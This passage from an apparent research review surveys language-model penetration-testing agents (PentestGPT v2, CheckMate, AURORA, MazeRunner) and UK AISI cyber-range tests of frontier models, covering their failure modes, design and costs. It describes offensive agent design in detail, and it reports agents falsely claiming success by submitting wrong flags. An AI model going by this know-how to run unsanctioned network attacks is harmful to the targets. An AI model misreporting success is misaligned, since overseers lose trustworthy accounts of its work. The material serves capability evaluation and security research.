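- VulnBot, a group of agents that divides an attack into three phases
- Cochise, which specialises in company networks running Windows

Each system was tested with four language models on three benchmarks. The first, XBOW, has 104 web challenges that usually take one to three steps. The second consists of the 13 machines from the original PentestGPT study. The third, GOAD, is a simulated company network of five Windows hosts, where a successful attack takes 5 to 10 linked steps across several hosts. No system took over more than two of the five hosts.

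The 200 failed runs mentioned earlier came from these tests. Two researchers sorted them separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They attributed 42% of the failures to gaps in tools or knowledge, because the agent had described the right attack but could not carry it out. In the other 58%, the agent had already used suitable tools successfully but failed to find a way to reach the goal. These failures of planning and memory took four forms.

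| Failure | Share of all failed runs | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 18% | The employee noted the room number an hour ago and goes looking for it again |
| Premature commitment | 16% | The employee tries every key in one lock without noticing the open window |
| Endless reconnaissance | 12% | The employee reads every sign in the building and never asks for a key |
| Broken chain | 12% | The employee has the key and the room number but never takes the key to the room |

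Gaps in tools and knowledge caused 68% of failures on the short web challenges, while planning and memory caused 79% on the longer Windows network tasks. Task length is a plausible explanation, because a longer attack gives an agent more findings to remember and more chances to choose a poor route. However, the benchmarks also test different skills, since attacking a website is different from moving through a company network. The overall split of 42% to 58% also depends on how many runs the researchers drew from each benchmark, so it is not a fixed property of language-model agents.

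Sorting runs by hand takes judgement, and Deng and colleagues don't report how often the two researchers initially disagreed. Each run was also given only one cause of failure, although an agent that issued a faulty command may also have been following a route that could not work.

One of their experiments suggests that this matters. They gave PentestGPT the documentation it lacked, to confirm that better tools would fix the first kind of failure. Its success on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%, which removed only about 15% of the failures, far fewer than the 68% they attributed to tools and knowledge. Documentation is only part of what an agent might lack, and some runs that got past one obstacle probably stopped at the next.

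### What the four failures look like

Agents forget because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and some systems delete the oldest text when the window fills up. A model can also stop using text that is still in the window. Deng and colleagues gave three models 50 short instructions from a penetration test, preceded by varying amounts of old output. The models followed 94% of the instructions correctly when the window was fairly empty, but 61% when it was 80% full.

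Researchers disagree about how much forgetting contributes to agents getting stuck. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat forgetting as a central problem, and their agent stores verified facts in a graph outside the model. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source systems and concluded that how the systems handled memory was a key factor in how well they performed.

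Lovelace and colleagues tested whether forgetting causes agents to get stuck by adding a store of past findings to two versions of PentestGPT. The store did not improve the outcome in either. In the newer version, the agent never repeated a search, so there were no lost findings to restore. The targets were too short to rule out forgetting in longer attacks, but the experiment shows that an agent can fail even when its memory is intact. In one run of the older version, the agent found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it mistook the decoy text inside the file for the password and then spent about ten rounds guessing.

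An agent that commits to one route too early often looks diligent. On a machine called Falafel, PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them. The scrambled text contained a clue to an easier way in, but the agent never re-examined it. Across the 13 machines, Deng and colleagues found that PentestGPT took an average of 12.4 steps along a route before switching to another.

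An agent can also make the opposite error and spend nearly all its effort on reconnaissance. Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer PentestGPT three times on Enigma, a practice machine that requires a longer attack. Each run used up its allowance of 60 decisions without gaining any access. The agent carried out between 56 and 59 tasks per run, nearly all of them surveys and tests, and in two runs it never attempted an attack. It kept dividing the same two services into smaller questions. No two tasks had the same objective, so it was not repeating work it had forgotten.

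In a broken chain, each stage works but the agent does not use the result of one stage in the next. Peng and colleagues included a challenge that required combining several weaknesses, and only about 17% of attempts did so. The rest either missed one of the weaknesses or found them all but could not combine them.

Peng and colleagues also describe agents that stopped early because they wrongly believed they had succeeded, a failure the table does not list separately. Each challenge hid a "flag", a piece of text that proves the attack succeeded. Eight of the 13 systems reported a false flag at least once, typically after mistaking similar-looking text for the real one. Stronger models did not eliminate the problem. Even an agent that plans well will not look for another route once it believes it has finished.

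### Judging how hard a route is

Deng and colleagues argue that all four planning failures occur because agents cannot judge, during an attack, how hard a route is. This weakness makes agents persist on dead-end routes. An agent that cannot tell whether its evidence is good enough also has no reason to stop collecting more. They extend the argument to forgetting, since an agent that does not track how full its context window is cannot tell when its reasoning is about to get worse.

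Bounty Hunter's future rewards and a POMDP planner's expected values both help with this judgement. A plain language-model agent calculates neither unless the model happens to reason that way.

Experiments on other tasks support part of the diagnosis. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of a programming task. Most models' estimates did not become more accurate as they worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. In another experiment, models could accept or decline tasks that paid for success and charged for failure. Their choices made sense given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. This fits the idea that agents persist because they overestimate their chances, rather than because they choose badly given their estimates.

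Models can also misjudge work they have already done. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewing finished attempts predicted that 77% had succeeded, but 22% had.

A small experiment by Deng and colleagues gives a more hopeful result. They asked GPT-4o how many steps remained on various routes through a Windows network. Its answers were wrong by about four steps on average, a large error when a whole attack takes 5 to 10. But it ranked the routes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect. So a model may be able to tell which of two routes is shorter even when it can't tell how long either is. That is mostly enough for choosing between routes, but not for deciding whether to give up altogether.

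### The second version of PentestGPT

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 around this diagnosis. It estimates a route's difficulty from how many steps seem to remain, how strong the evidence is, how full the context window is, and how often attempts on that route have succeeded. It gathers more information when the estimated difficulty is high, attacks when it is low, and drops a route if the estimate stays high. It can return to a dropped route if it later finds a password that might help there. It stores the tree of routes and the list of findings outside the model, so they are not lost as the record grows.

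Deng and colleagues report the most direct test of this diagnosis, but it is also the least documented. They say that adding difficulty estimates to agents reduced planning failures from 58% to 27%, while failures from gaps in tools and knowledge stayed at 42%. These figures appear in their introduction, which does not say which agents or models they used or how many runs they made. The percentages are probably shares of the runs that originally failed, because shares of the remaining failures would have to add up to 100%. If so, about 31 of every 100 runs that had failed would now succeed.

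The tests of the complete system are better documented. With its two strongest models, PentestGPT v2 took over the same four of the five Windows hosts in all three trials. The four older systems in the comparison took over at most two. Deng and colleagues left out Cochise, which had reached two hosts with earlier models, because they thought its specialisation would make the comparison uneven.

They also built the system up in stages to see what each part contributed, using GPT-5.2.

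| Version | Web challenges solved | Machines taken over, of 13 | Windows hosts taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can run commands | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and a search tree | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the short web challenges and made no difference on the Windows network, which agrees with the failure study. The difficulty estimates do not explain the whole increase from two hosts to four, because the separate memory accounts for one of the two extra hosts. The third row also combines the estimates with a search tree, which could help without them. In a smaller test on other machines, Deng and colleagues stopped the estimates from influencing which route the agent tried next, and the share of subtasks it completed fell from 73.8% to 68.4%.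 They had adjusted the system on those same machines, so the true effect may be smaller.

The basic agent in the first row matched the older systems on the Windows network and scored 54% on the web challenges, within their range of 50% to 61%. Several years of specialised design had given the older systems little advantage over a model that could simply run commands.

PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 machines, PlayerTwo, which uses a communication format with no public documentation. The agent found the right service and tried to attack it, but its first attempts failed and it could not predict how many steps remained. It took both as signs that the route was hopeless and abandoned it, although the route was correct. An estimate based on past failures cannot distinguish an impossible route from one that needs a new idea.

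### Results from other researchers

In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested PentestGPT v2 and Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic, on ten practice machines released between February and April 2026. They told the agents not to consult published solutions and checked the records for signs that they had. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PentestGPT v2 completed 36.2% of the 149 subtasks and Claude Code completed 34.2%, a difference of three subtasks. Each agent gained ordinary access to two machines and full control of none.

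This is much weaker than the original results. Deng and colleagues had also entered PentestGPT v2 in a live competition in 2025, where it gained control of 10 of 13 new machines. They noted that solutions were not available until the season ended. Li and colleagues say that the original evaluation accounted only for when official solutions were released, while the agent could search the web for other people's solutions.

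An analysis of failed runs found planning errors in 13 of PentestGPT v2's 19 unsuccessful runs, compared with 11 of Claude Code's 20. If PentestGPT v2's difficulty estimates had removed the main cause of planning failures, it should have had fewer runs with planning errors than Claude Code.

Li and colleagues' result calls for caution because they were presenting a rival system, MazeRunner, which completed 47.7% of the subtasks in their own test. The two teams may also have tested different software. Deng and colleagues describe a single agent with a search tree, while Li and colleagues describe a derivative of Claude Code that creates helper agents while it runs. Li and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence about the software they ran than about the value of estimating difficulty.

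### The narrowing gap between designs

Deng and colleagues argue that most earlier designs compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. PentestGPT's summaries helped a model that could process little text at once. Dividing work among several agents helped models that followed long instructions poorly. As models improve, these additions should matter less.

The paper's own figures only partly support its claim that a stronger model narrows the gap between systems. The five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap halved as a share of the weakest system's score, but shrank only from 12 to 9 percentage points. On the 13 machines, the reported range narrowed from 4–6 machines to 7–8, but this leaves out Cochise, which compromised four with either model. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines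 to four.

These figures are also the best of three attempts, so they show how well a system does at its best. An agent that takes over a particular machine in one attempt out of three, on average, has about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Deng and colleagues also report an average for PentestGPT v2 on the web challenges, and at 89% it is only slightly below the best score of 91%.

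Comparisons with general programming agents provide stronger evidence. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex on the same 104 web challenges without hacking-specific additions. With GPT-5, Codex solved an average of 67.3%, while the best of the five specialised systems had solved 49% with the same model. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two teams set up the challenges differently, and Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of them.

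PentestGPT v2 did better in this comparison. With GPT-5.2, it averaged 83% and Codex averaged 79.8%, a gap of about three points. Its higher score of 85% was again the best of three runs. Instructions written specially for security work lowered Codex's score in this test.

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave every system the same model. Two programming agents with simple instructions scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised systems, although one specialised system scored 83. Good design can evidently still help, but a more complicated design is not necessarily better.

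Newer models have since overtaken those used in both parts of Deng and colleagues' work. The failure study used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and the tests of PentestGPT v2 used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex averaged 92.3% on the web challenges, higher than PentestGPT v2's best score with any model. Its failed attempts cost about eight times as much as its successful ones, as one would expect if the agent kept pursuing attack routes that didn't work, though harder challenges would also take longer.

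The web challenges are short, so they provide little evidence about planning over a long attack. Lovelace and colleagues provide some, using two later models. Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three of their shorter targets in every run they counted. The three runs that stalled on Enigma used the newer Claude Opus 5. The surrounding program may have contributed to the stalls, because its developers had already seen it divide tasks too finely on the same machine. Three runs are also too few to show how common the problem is. Neither the model's memory nor a lack of tools was the cause, since the agent kept finding new things to test until it reached its limit on decisions.

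## CheckMate, a language model joined to a classical planner

The agents in the previous section rely on a language model to work out which actions are possible, choose among them and keep track of what has happened. CheckMate, which Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, gives part of that work to a classical planner. The planner lists the possible actions, and the language model chooses one, carries it out and interprets the result.

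Before building CheckMate, Wang and colleagues tested four specialised penetration-testing systems and three general programming agents. Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.5 model did much better than the rest. Its performance depended on both the agent program and the model, since neither Sonnet 4.5 in a different agent program nor Claude Code with a smaller OpenAI model confirmed a usable weakness on any target.

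They also found three faults in how Claude Code worked. It jumped between lines of attack and left some half finished. It skipped steps in its reasoning, such as finding out a program's version before choosing an attack. And it often wrote its own scripts when an established security tool would have been faster. CheckMate is designed to address these faults.

### Planner, executor and perceptor

Wang and colleagues divide every automated penetration-testing system into three parts:

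- The **planner** determines which actions are possible and which of them is most valuable.
- The **executor** turns the chosen action into exact commands and runs them.
- The **perceptor** turns the output into a form the planner can use.

This makes it easier to compare systems. In the original PentestGPT, a language model was both planner and perceptor, and a person ran the commands. Caldera's parsers are perceptors. A plain language-model agent doesn't need a separate perceptor because the model reads the raw output itself.

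CheckMate's actions have preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. If a survey identifies a web application, this satisfies a precondition of every action designed for that application. Other conditions concern web addresses, usernames and passwords.

The developers define these actions in advance and pair each with short instructions for the executor. The planner fills in blanks in the instructions from its record of facts, much as Caldera does with its abilities. The model therefore doesn't have to remember the target's address or work out how to use an unfamiliar tool.

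### Filling in unknown effects

A classical planner normally needs to know the effects of every action before it starts, but nobody knows what a survey will find until it has run. CheckMate labels such effects as unknown and fills them in afterwards. It works in a loop:

1. The planner checks whether the known facts allow a complete plan for reaching the goal. If they do, CheckMate carries out that plan.
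2. If they don't, the planner lists the actions that are possible now.
3. The language model picks one, and an agent carries it out.
4. If the action's effects were known in advance, CheckMate adds them to its record. If they were unknown, the perceptor reads the output and writes new facts.
5. The loop repeats until CheckMate reaches the goal or runs out of actions, in which case it reports failure.

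In the office example, the employee knows that reading the names on the doors will reveal the colleague's room number, but doesn't yet know the number. After reading them, the employee can replace the blank with "the colleague's office is room 241" and ask for the right key.

CheckMate waits for the real result of a search before planning past it, whereas MITRE's planners guessed the result or assumed the best one. CheckMate therefore avoids basing plans on discoveries that never happen, but it can look ahead only through actions whose effects are already known.

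The perceptor uses fixed rules for output in a regular format and a language model for everything else. The rules always give the same result for the same output. The model could misread a result and add a false fact, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

CheckMate keeps the facts outside the model, so they are not lost as the attack proceeds. A password found in the third step is still in the record at the thirtieth, and in each round the planner checks it against the preconditions of every action. An option that the model did not choose early on also stays on the list.

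CheckMate must also keep track of the actions it has tried, because the facts alone don't prevent it from repeating a search that found nothing. Wang and colleagues write that it avoids repeating actions and stops once it has explored them all, but their outline of the algorithm omits the step that marks an action as tried.

When an action fails, CheckMate already has a list of the other possible actions, and it stops when the list is empty. A plain agent has no such list and no such rule for stopping. But an empty list means only that CheckMate has run out of the actions its developers supplied, so a person might still find a way in.

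The planner also does only half of planning as Wang and colleagues define it. It determines which options are possible, and the language model uses its general knowledge to estimate which is most valuable. Unlike Bounty Hunter, CheckMate does not calculate future rewards, so the model can still choose a poor route even when the planner's list of options is correct.

### Results on 120 vulnerable applications

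Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets drawn at random from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications. They measured progress with eleven milestones, starting with a survey of the target, and manually compared each run with the known solution.

CheckMate reached the seventh milestone, an interactive session with an ordinary user's rights, in 88% of its attempts. The older specialised systems rarely got past the fourth, obtaining a method of attack. Wang and colleagues report that CheckMate's success rate was more than 20% higher than Claude Code's when both used the same model. If that figure refers to the seventh milestone, Claude Code reached it in roughly 70% of attempts or fewer.

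On the 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate's costs were 53% lower than Claude Code's and its times were 54% lower. The approximate figures for Claude Code in the table follow from these percentages. Both systems ran each task three times to test their consistency.

| | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $0.68 | About $1.45 |
| Average time per task | 7.75 minutes | About 17 minutes |
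| Tasks solved in all three attempts | 100% | 75% |
| Typical variation in cost, as a share of the average | 13% | 45% |
| Typical variation in time, as a share of the average | 9% | 33% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the savings to the planner. Claude Code has to write out its plans and reasoning as text, and the user pays for every word, while a classical planner computes a plan at almost no cost.

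The gap in consistency is smaller than it may look, because a system that succeeds in 91% of single attempts has only about a 75% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Claude Code was therefore fairly reliable on these tasks, though a user who can run only one test would still prefer the more consistent system.

Comparing costs on tasks that both systems could solve is reasonable, since a failed run has no finishing time. But it leaves out runs in which an agent gets stuck, which are often the most expensive. The savings therefore apply to tasks that both systems can solve, and they don't show how much CheckMate spends before it gives up on a hard one.

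Wang and colleagues also tested whether something simpler would work as well. They gave one version of Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 specialised tools and templates. Another version kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every command. Both changes made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest, so its advantage probably doesn't come from either tool knowledge or a written plan alone.

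It could still come mostly from the prepared actions. None of the versions kept CheckMate's prepared actions but removed its planner, for example by letting the model choose freely from the whole set. That comparison would show how much checking preconditions contributes.

### Three steps against twenty-six

One target was a server running an old version of a messaging program. CheckMate took control of it in three steps. It surveyed the machine and identified the program, examined the program's web page to confirm the exact version, and chose an attack that matched that version. It could have attacked as soon as it identified the program, but it confirmed the version first.

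Claude Code took 26 steps. Its first two attempts to examine the machine failed because it lacked the necessary permissions. It could have fixed this simply by rerunning the same commands with higher rights, but it wrote its own scanning scripts instead.

The substitute method worked, but badly. Claude Code checked the first 100 ports where a service might be listening, then 1,000, then a list of common ones, and found the program only when it widened the search again. It then switched repeatedly between identifying the version, guessing passwords and preparing attacks. It never matched the version to the most suitable attack, and spent a long time on two weaker ones.

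However, the example doesn't show CheckMate recovering from a failure, because none of its three steps failed. It avoided Claude Code's first problems partly because its developers had already decided how to survey a machine thoroughly. Its executor is also a language-model agent, so if a prepared action had caused the same permissions error, the agent might have responded just as badly. The step counts aren't quite comparable, since CheckMate's first step combined several checks that would have been separate steps for Claude Code.

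### Short attacks and prepared actions

Classical planning should help most with long attacks, in which early findings matter many steps later. The Vulhub targets hardly test this, because each one usually contains a single vulnerable application. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the targets may offer no way to reach the later milestones, such as moving to another machine. The results show that CheckMate is efficient and consistent on short attacks.

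The targets may also be familiar to the models. Three of CheckMate's authors later worked on MazeRunner, the rival to PentestGPT v2. Li and colleagues found in that work that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 fully compromised the Vulhub targets they tried, and that models readily recognised such targets and recalled known solutions. Wang and colleagues had removed identifying labels from their 120 targets, which makes recognition harder, but a model can still recognise a well-known vulnerable program once it has identified the version.

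The prepared actions limit CheckMate in another way, because the developers have to decide which tools to include and what each one requires and produces. Wang and colleagues note more broadly that fixed sets of actions are too restrictive for penetration testing, but that relying on a language model to propose actions makes a system hard to improve methodically.

### AURORA and its 5,555 actions

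AURORA, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, reduces the work of describing actions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Sands to Mansions*, used a language model to read the documentation of five attack tools and write the preconditions and effects of each action. The model had to use a fixed vocabulary, and AURORA discarded any action that the vocabulary could not describe, which left 5,555 actions.

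To check the descriptions, two researchers independently wrote their own for 150 actions. The model's preconditions matched theirs exactly for 93% of the actions, and its effects matched for 86%. Without detailed guidance, the model got the preconditions or effects wrong for 58%. Discarding actions that don't fit the vocabulary removes some errors, but it can't catch those where the model confidently picks the wrong term.

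AURORA is for adversary emulation, which means imitating a particular group of attackers. A language model extracts the group's techniques from a published threat report, and the planner gives higher rewards to actions that resemble those techniques. In a test with 50 reports, this increased the average number of matching techniques in an attack from 13 to 17.

AURORA plans an attack in twelve stages, from first access to final damage, because a single goal would produce a short attack and a long list of goals would fail if any one were impossible. It finds a sequence of actions for one stage, adds their effects to its description of the network, and then plans the next stage.

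Wang, Li and colleagues produced attacks from 250 reports this way. The attacks averaged 55 steps. They also checked that the steps depended on one another, for example that an attack sends out the data it collected earlier. The empty folder in the Bounty Hunter documentation would fail that check.

If an action fails to run, AURORA removes it from the available actions and plans the current stage again. If no other sequence achieves that stage, it skips to the next. The older classical planners lacked this recovery step. But AURORA removes an action even if a small correction would have made it work, and it does not rate related actions as less promising after the failure.

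AURORA can rely on predicted effects because it assumes that the user has already described the network, including its software, layout and known weaknesses. Wang, Li and colleagues write that for penetration testing, where the tester lacks that information, AURORA would have to handle incomplete knowledge and uncertain effects, and turn observations into facts. CheckMate does these things, but the published evidence for it comes mostly from short attacks, whereas AURORA's attacks are long but run on networks described to it in advance.

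### Whether stronger models still need a planner

Wang and colleagues justified CheckMate partly by citing research that found language models poor at long chains of reasoning. That research has dated quickly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models and classical planners 360 new problems, such as arranging deliveries and stacking blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234.

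Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful word in the problems with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so it was not relying mainly on familiar words. The classical planners still needed far less computing power than the language models, typically only seconds on one processor core. Unlike theirs, a language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, so the researchers checked every plan with a separate program.

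These problems came with full descriptions of the starting point, the goal and every action. An attacker on an unfamiliar network has no such description, so the results don't show that models can manage an attack unaided. They do weaken one argument for CheckMate. If a model can search a well-described problem as well as a classical planner can, CheckMate's descriptions and its record of facts may matter more than its search method.

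The benefit of a formal planner also varies between models of similar age. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a system that translates problems into PDDL for a planner substantially improved GPT-5.4's results on a standard set of planning problems. It made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which solved about 97% of the problems without it. Two smaller or older models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gained about 15 percentage points.

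Research on agents that build machine-learning systems gives more reason for doubt. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that, for strong models, adding search trees or separating the planner from the executor brought little benefit and often made results worse. One proposed explanation is that developers now train models on long tasks with real tools, so the models have already learned much of what the added structure used to provide.

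In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) describe the same trend in penetration testing, where simpler programs with stronger models gradually replaced complicated ones. Cochise has only 630 lines of code. With Gemini 3 Flash and with Claude Opus 4.7, it took control of all three parts of a simulated company network in three of five runs. Cochise still separates planning from execution, but a language model does the planning and keeps a written task tree. A simpler agent without this separation broke into the network in trial runs but got no further. Happe and Cito caution that this result comes from one agent with one model at one point in time.

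MazeRunner is the closest comparison to CheckMate because both were tested against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. It keeps tasks and clues in a permanent external record, but a language model plans the attack instead of a classical planner, and another language model reviews each failure. The reviewer can suggest correcting the action, finding a missing precondition or switching to another route. On ten new practice machines, MazeRunner gained at least ordinary access to six and full control of two, while Claude Code gained ordinary access to two. An external record and a separate review of failures can apparently help without a classical planner, though the system's own developers ran the test.

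The kind of structure matters. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, the specialised system that scored 83 kept one graph of its tasks and another of its findings. VulnBot also planned with a graph but scored 27, partly because it had to finish each phase before starting the next. PentestGPT, which used a task tree, scored 18. A system that ran several agents in parallel along different routes scored highest, at 88. None of the 13 systems used a classical planner.

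Lovelace and colleagues give the best reason to think that agents still need help with planning. The version of PentestGPT that they describe stalled on Enigma even though it had a complete record and a conventional program checked each task before it ran. They suggest making the agent commit to a specific line of attack, limiting the effort it can spend there, and forcing it to change course when it reaches the limit. CheckMate's fixed list would probably keep an agent from surveying forever, since the model would eventually run out of surveys to choose, but it would not force the model to attack before then.

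None of these 2026 studies tests a new model both with and without CheckMate's planner. Such a test would need a long attack on an unfamiliar network, with the same prepared actions available to both versions. So CheckMate's advantage over Claude Code is established only for Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

Some organisations may have other reasons to use a planner even if its advantage in success rates disappears. Happe and Cito point out that privacy concerns lead some users to choose small models they can run themselves, and these models benefit more from added structure. A structured system also produces clearer logs and gives people a place to approve or block actions. With CheckMate, a tester can see which actions were possible at each step and which facts made them possible. The list of possible actions does not fully control what happens, however,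 because the agent that carries out each action can still write and run its own commands.

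## Frontier models on simulated networks

CheckMate and most of its rivals worked on small targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether the strongest models can carry an attack through a whole network. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where most steps of an attack depend on earlier ones.

AISI began with simpler tests, including puzzles in which a model has to find a hidden flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles.

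Even a hard hacking puzzle tests one skill at a time. A simulated network, or range, also tests whether an agent can keep track of its goal, remember what it has found and continue after a step fails. An agent with all the necessary technical skills may still not reach its target because it forgets where the target is or gives up after one failed attempt.

Recovery is especially valuable in long attacks. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attack, it will finish about 19% of its runs. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same independent chance of success, it will finish about 92%. This calculation is simplified, because real steps differ in difficulty and a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first.

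### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from the first survey to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

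The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April 2026 could not complete it. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing section, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

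### Average steps and full completions

For each range, AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and how many of its attempts reach the end. The table adds results from July 2026, taken from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

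| Model on The Last Ones | Average progress, of 32 steps | Attempts completed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The average can hide a wide spread. The April version averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but three of those completed all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. The same calculation gives an average of about 15 steps for Kimi K3's nine unsuccessful attempts. Most attempts by both models stopped around the middle of the attack rather than near the end, and a few got past whatever had stopped the others.

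Completion is the stricter measure, because an attacker who needs control of the whole network gains little from a good average. But it doesn't show how far the failed attempts got, and ten attempts is a small sample. A model that would finish half its attempts in the long run has about a 17% chance of finishing three or fewer out of ten. The improvement from three completions to six between versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck, although the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest that the later version was stronger.

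Some evidence suggests that ranges measure more than the puzzles do. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks that each tested a particular skill. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. This would make sense if GLM-5.2 had the individual skills but was worse at combining them over a long attack. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

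### What a larger budget buys

Each attempt on a range can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Average progress on The Last Ones rises as the models use more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a higher one.

With a larger token budget, an agent that fails can make more attempts at a difficult step or go back and survey a machine it had passed over. The extra tokens help only if the agent uses them to try something different. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as the eleventh, then stalled. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. They may be better at using further attempts, but AISI did not test that explanation.

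The narrow tasks, which AISI capped at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, show the effect of a limit more clearly. AISI estimates that six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A test with a tight budget can therefore record a failure for an agent that only needed longer to recover. AISI later found that raising these limits also changes how fast the strongest models appear to be improving.

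A full attempt costs much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. At the developers' advertised prices in July 2026, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress of the three, so the price of an attempt doesn't reliably indicate the price of a completed attack.

### Models released in autumn 2026

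Completing The Last Ones was still new in April. By July, four closed models, whose developers control access to them, had done it, and Kimi K3 had become the fifth model to succeed. Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, which would make misuse harder to control because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a copy running on someone else's computer.

Tests of later models suggest that the improvement continued. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. These are the developers' own assessments, and they cover many skills besides attacking networks, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

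Irregular, an outside company that specialises in testing AI security, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a variety of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It was also not noticeably better at evasion than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% compared with 51%. A simulated network with no defenders would not test evasion, because nobody is trying to detect the agent.

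### A network with nobody defending it

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts. Like Hoffmann's models, the ranges leave out the chance that a failed attempt alerts someone. A failure only uses up tokens, but a method that depends on many attempts would be much riskier on a defended network.

AISI and CAISI also point out that The Last Ones contains an intentional attack path, so a route to the end exists. An agent is therefore always right to keep looking, and the range can't test whether it would recognise a hopeless attack and stop. That is a large omission for a test of planning, since earlier language-model agents often misjudged when to give up on a route.

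AISI instructed the models to attack, gave them access to the network, and tested the US models with some of their developers' safeguards switched off. The results are evidence, as AISI also describes them, of what a model can do when someone directs it at a small, weakly defended network. They don't show how often a model would attempt an attack unprompted, or how it would fare against an organisation with a working security team.

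AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluators should move beyond puzzles and passive targets to environments with active defenders.

### Breaking into 300 servers

The ranges begin after the attacker has access, but another large test covered the break-in. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models on 300 servers. They chose 30 known flaws in free software and built ten servers around each. For each flaw, five servers ran one harmless service alongside the vulnerable one, and five ran three harmless services alongside it.

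The researchers gave the agent the server's address and told it to open an interactive session on it. The agent had general surveying tools and a library of known attacks, but wasn't told what the server was running. It kept the last three rounds in full and a summary of earlier ones. Each attempt ended after about 40 steps or 40 minutes, and the researchers counted a server as compromised if any of three attempts succeeded.

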